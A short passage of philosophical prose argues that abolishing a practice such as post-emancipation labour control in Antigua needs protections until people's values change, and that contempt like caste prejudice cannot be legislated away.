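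Ending a practice is never completely separate from changing values. Ending it can change people's values, as the study of state marriage laws suggests, and people who keep their old values can bring the practice back in another form. Antigua's planters still thought of the freed people mainly as labour for their estates, and they had a Contract Act within months. Few freed people could vote, so they had little chance to stop it. A sudden reform therefore needs protection until values catch up. In Antigua, that would have meant votes and land for the freed people, or at least a government in London willing to strike down the Act.

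Some wrongs also consist partly in what people value. When a low-born family sits down at the front of the temple, the woman beside them may move her skirt away. The family has as much reason to want her contempt to end today as to want the seat. But nobody can abolish contempt by law, and if the assembly could remove it overnight, doing so would raise all the earlier objections about changing people's minds without their consent. The family can have the seat at once but may have to wait for her respect, and the most the island can do is make sure their land, wages and safety don't depend on it.
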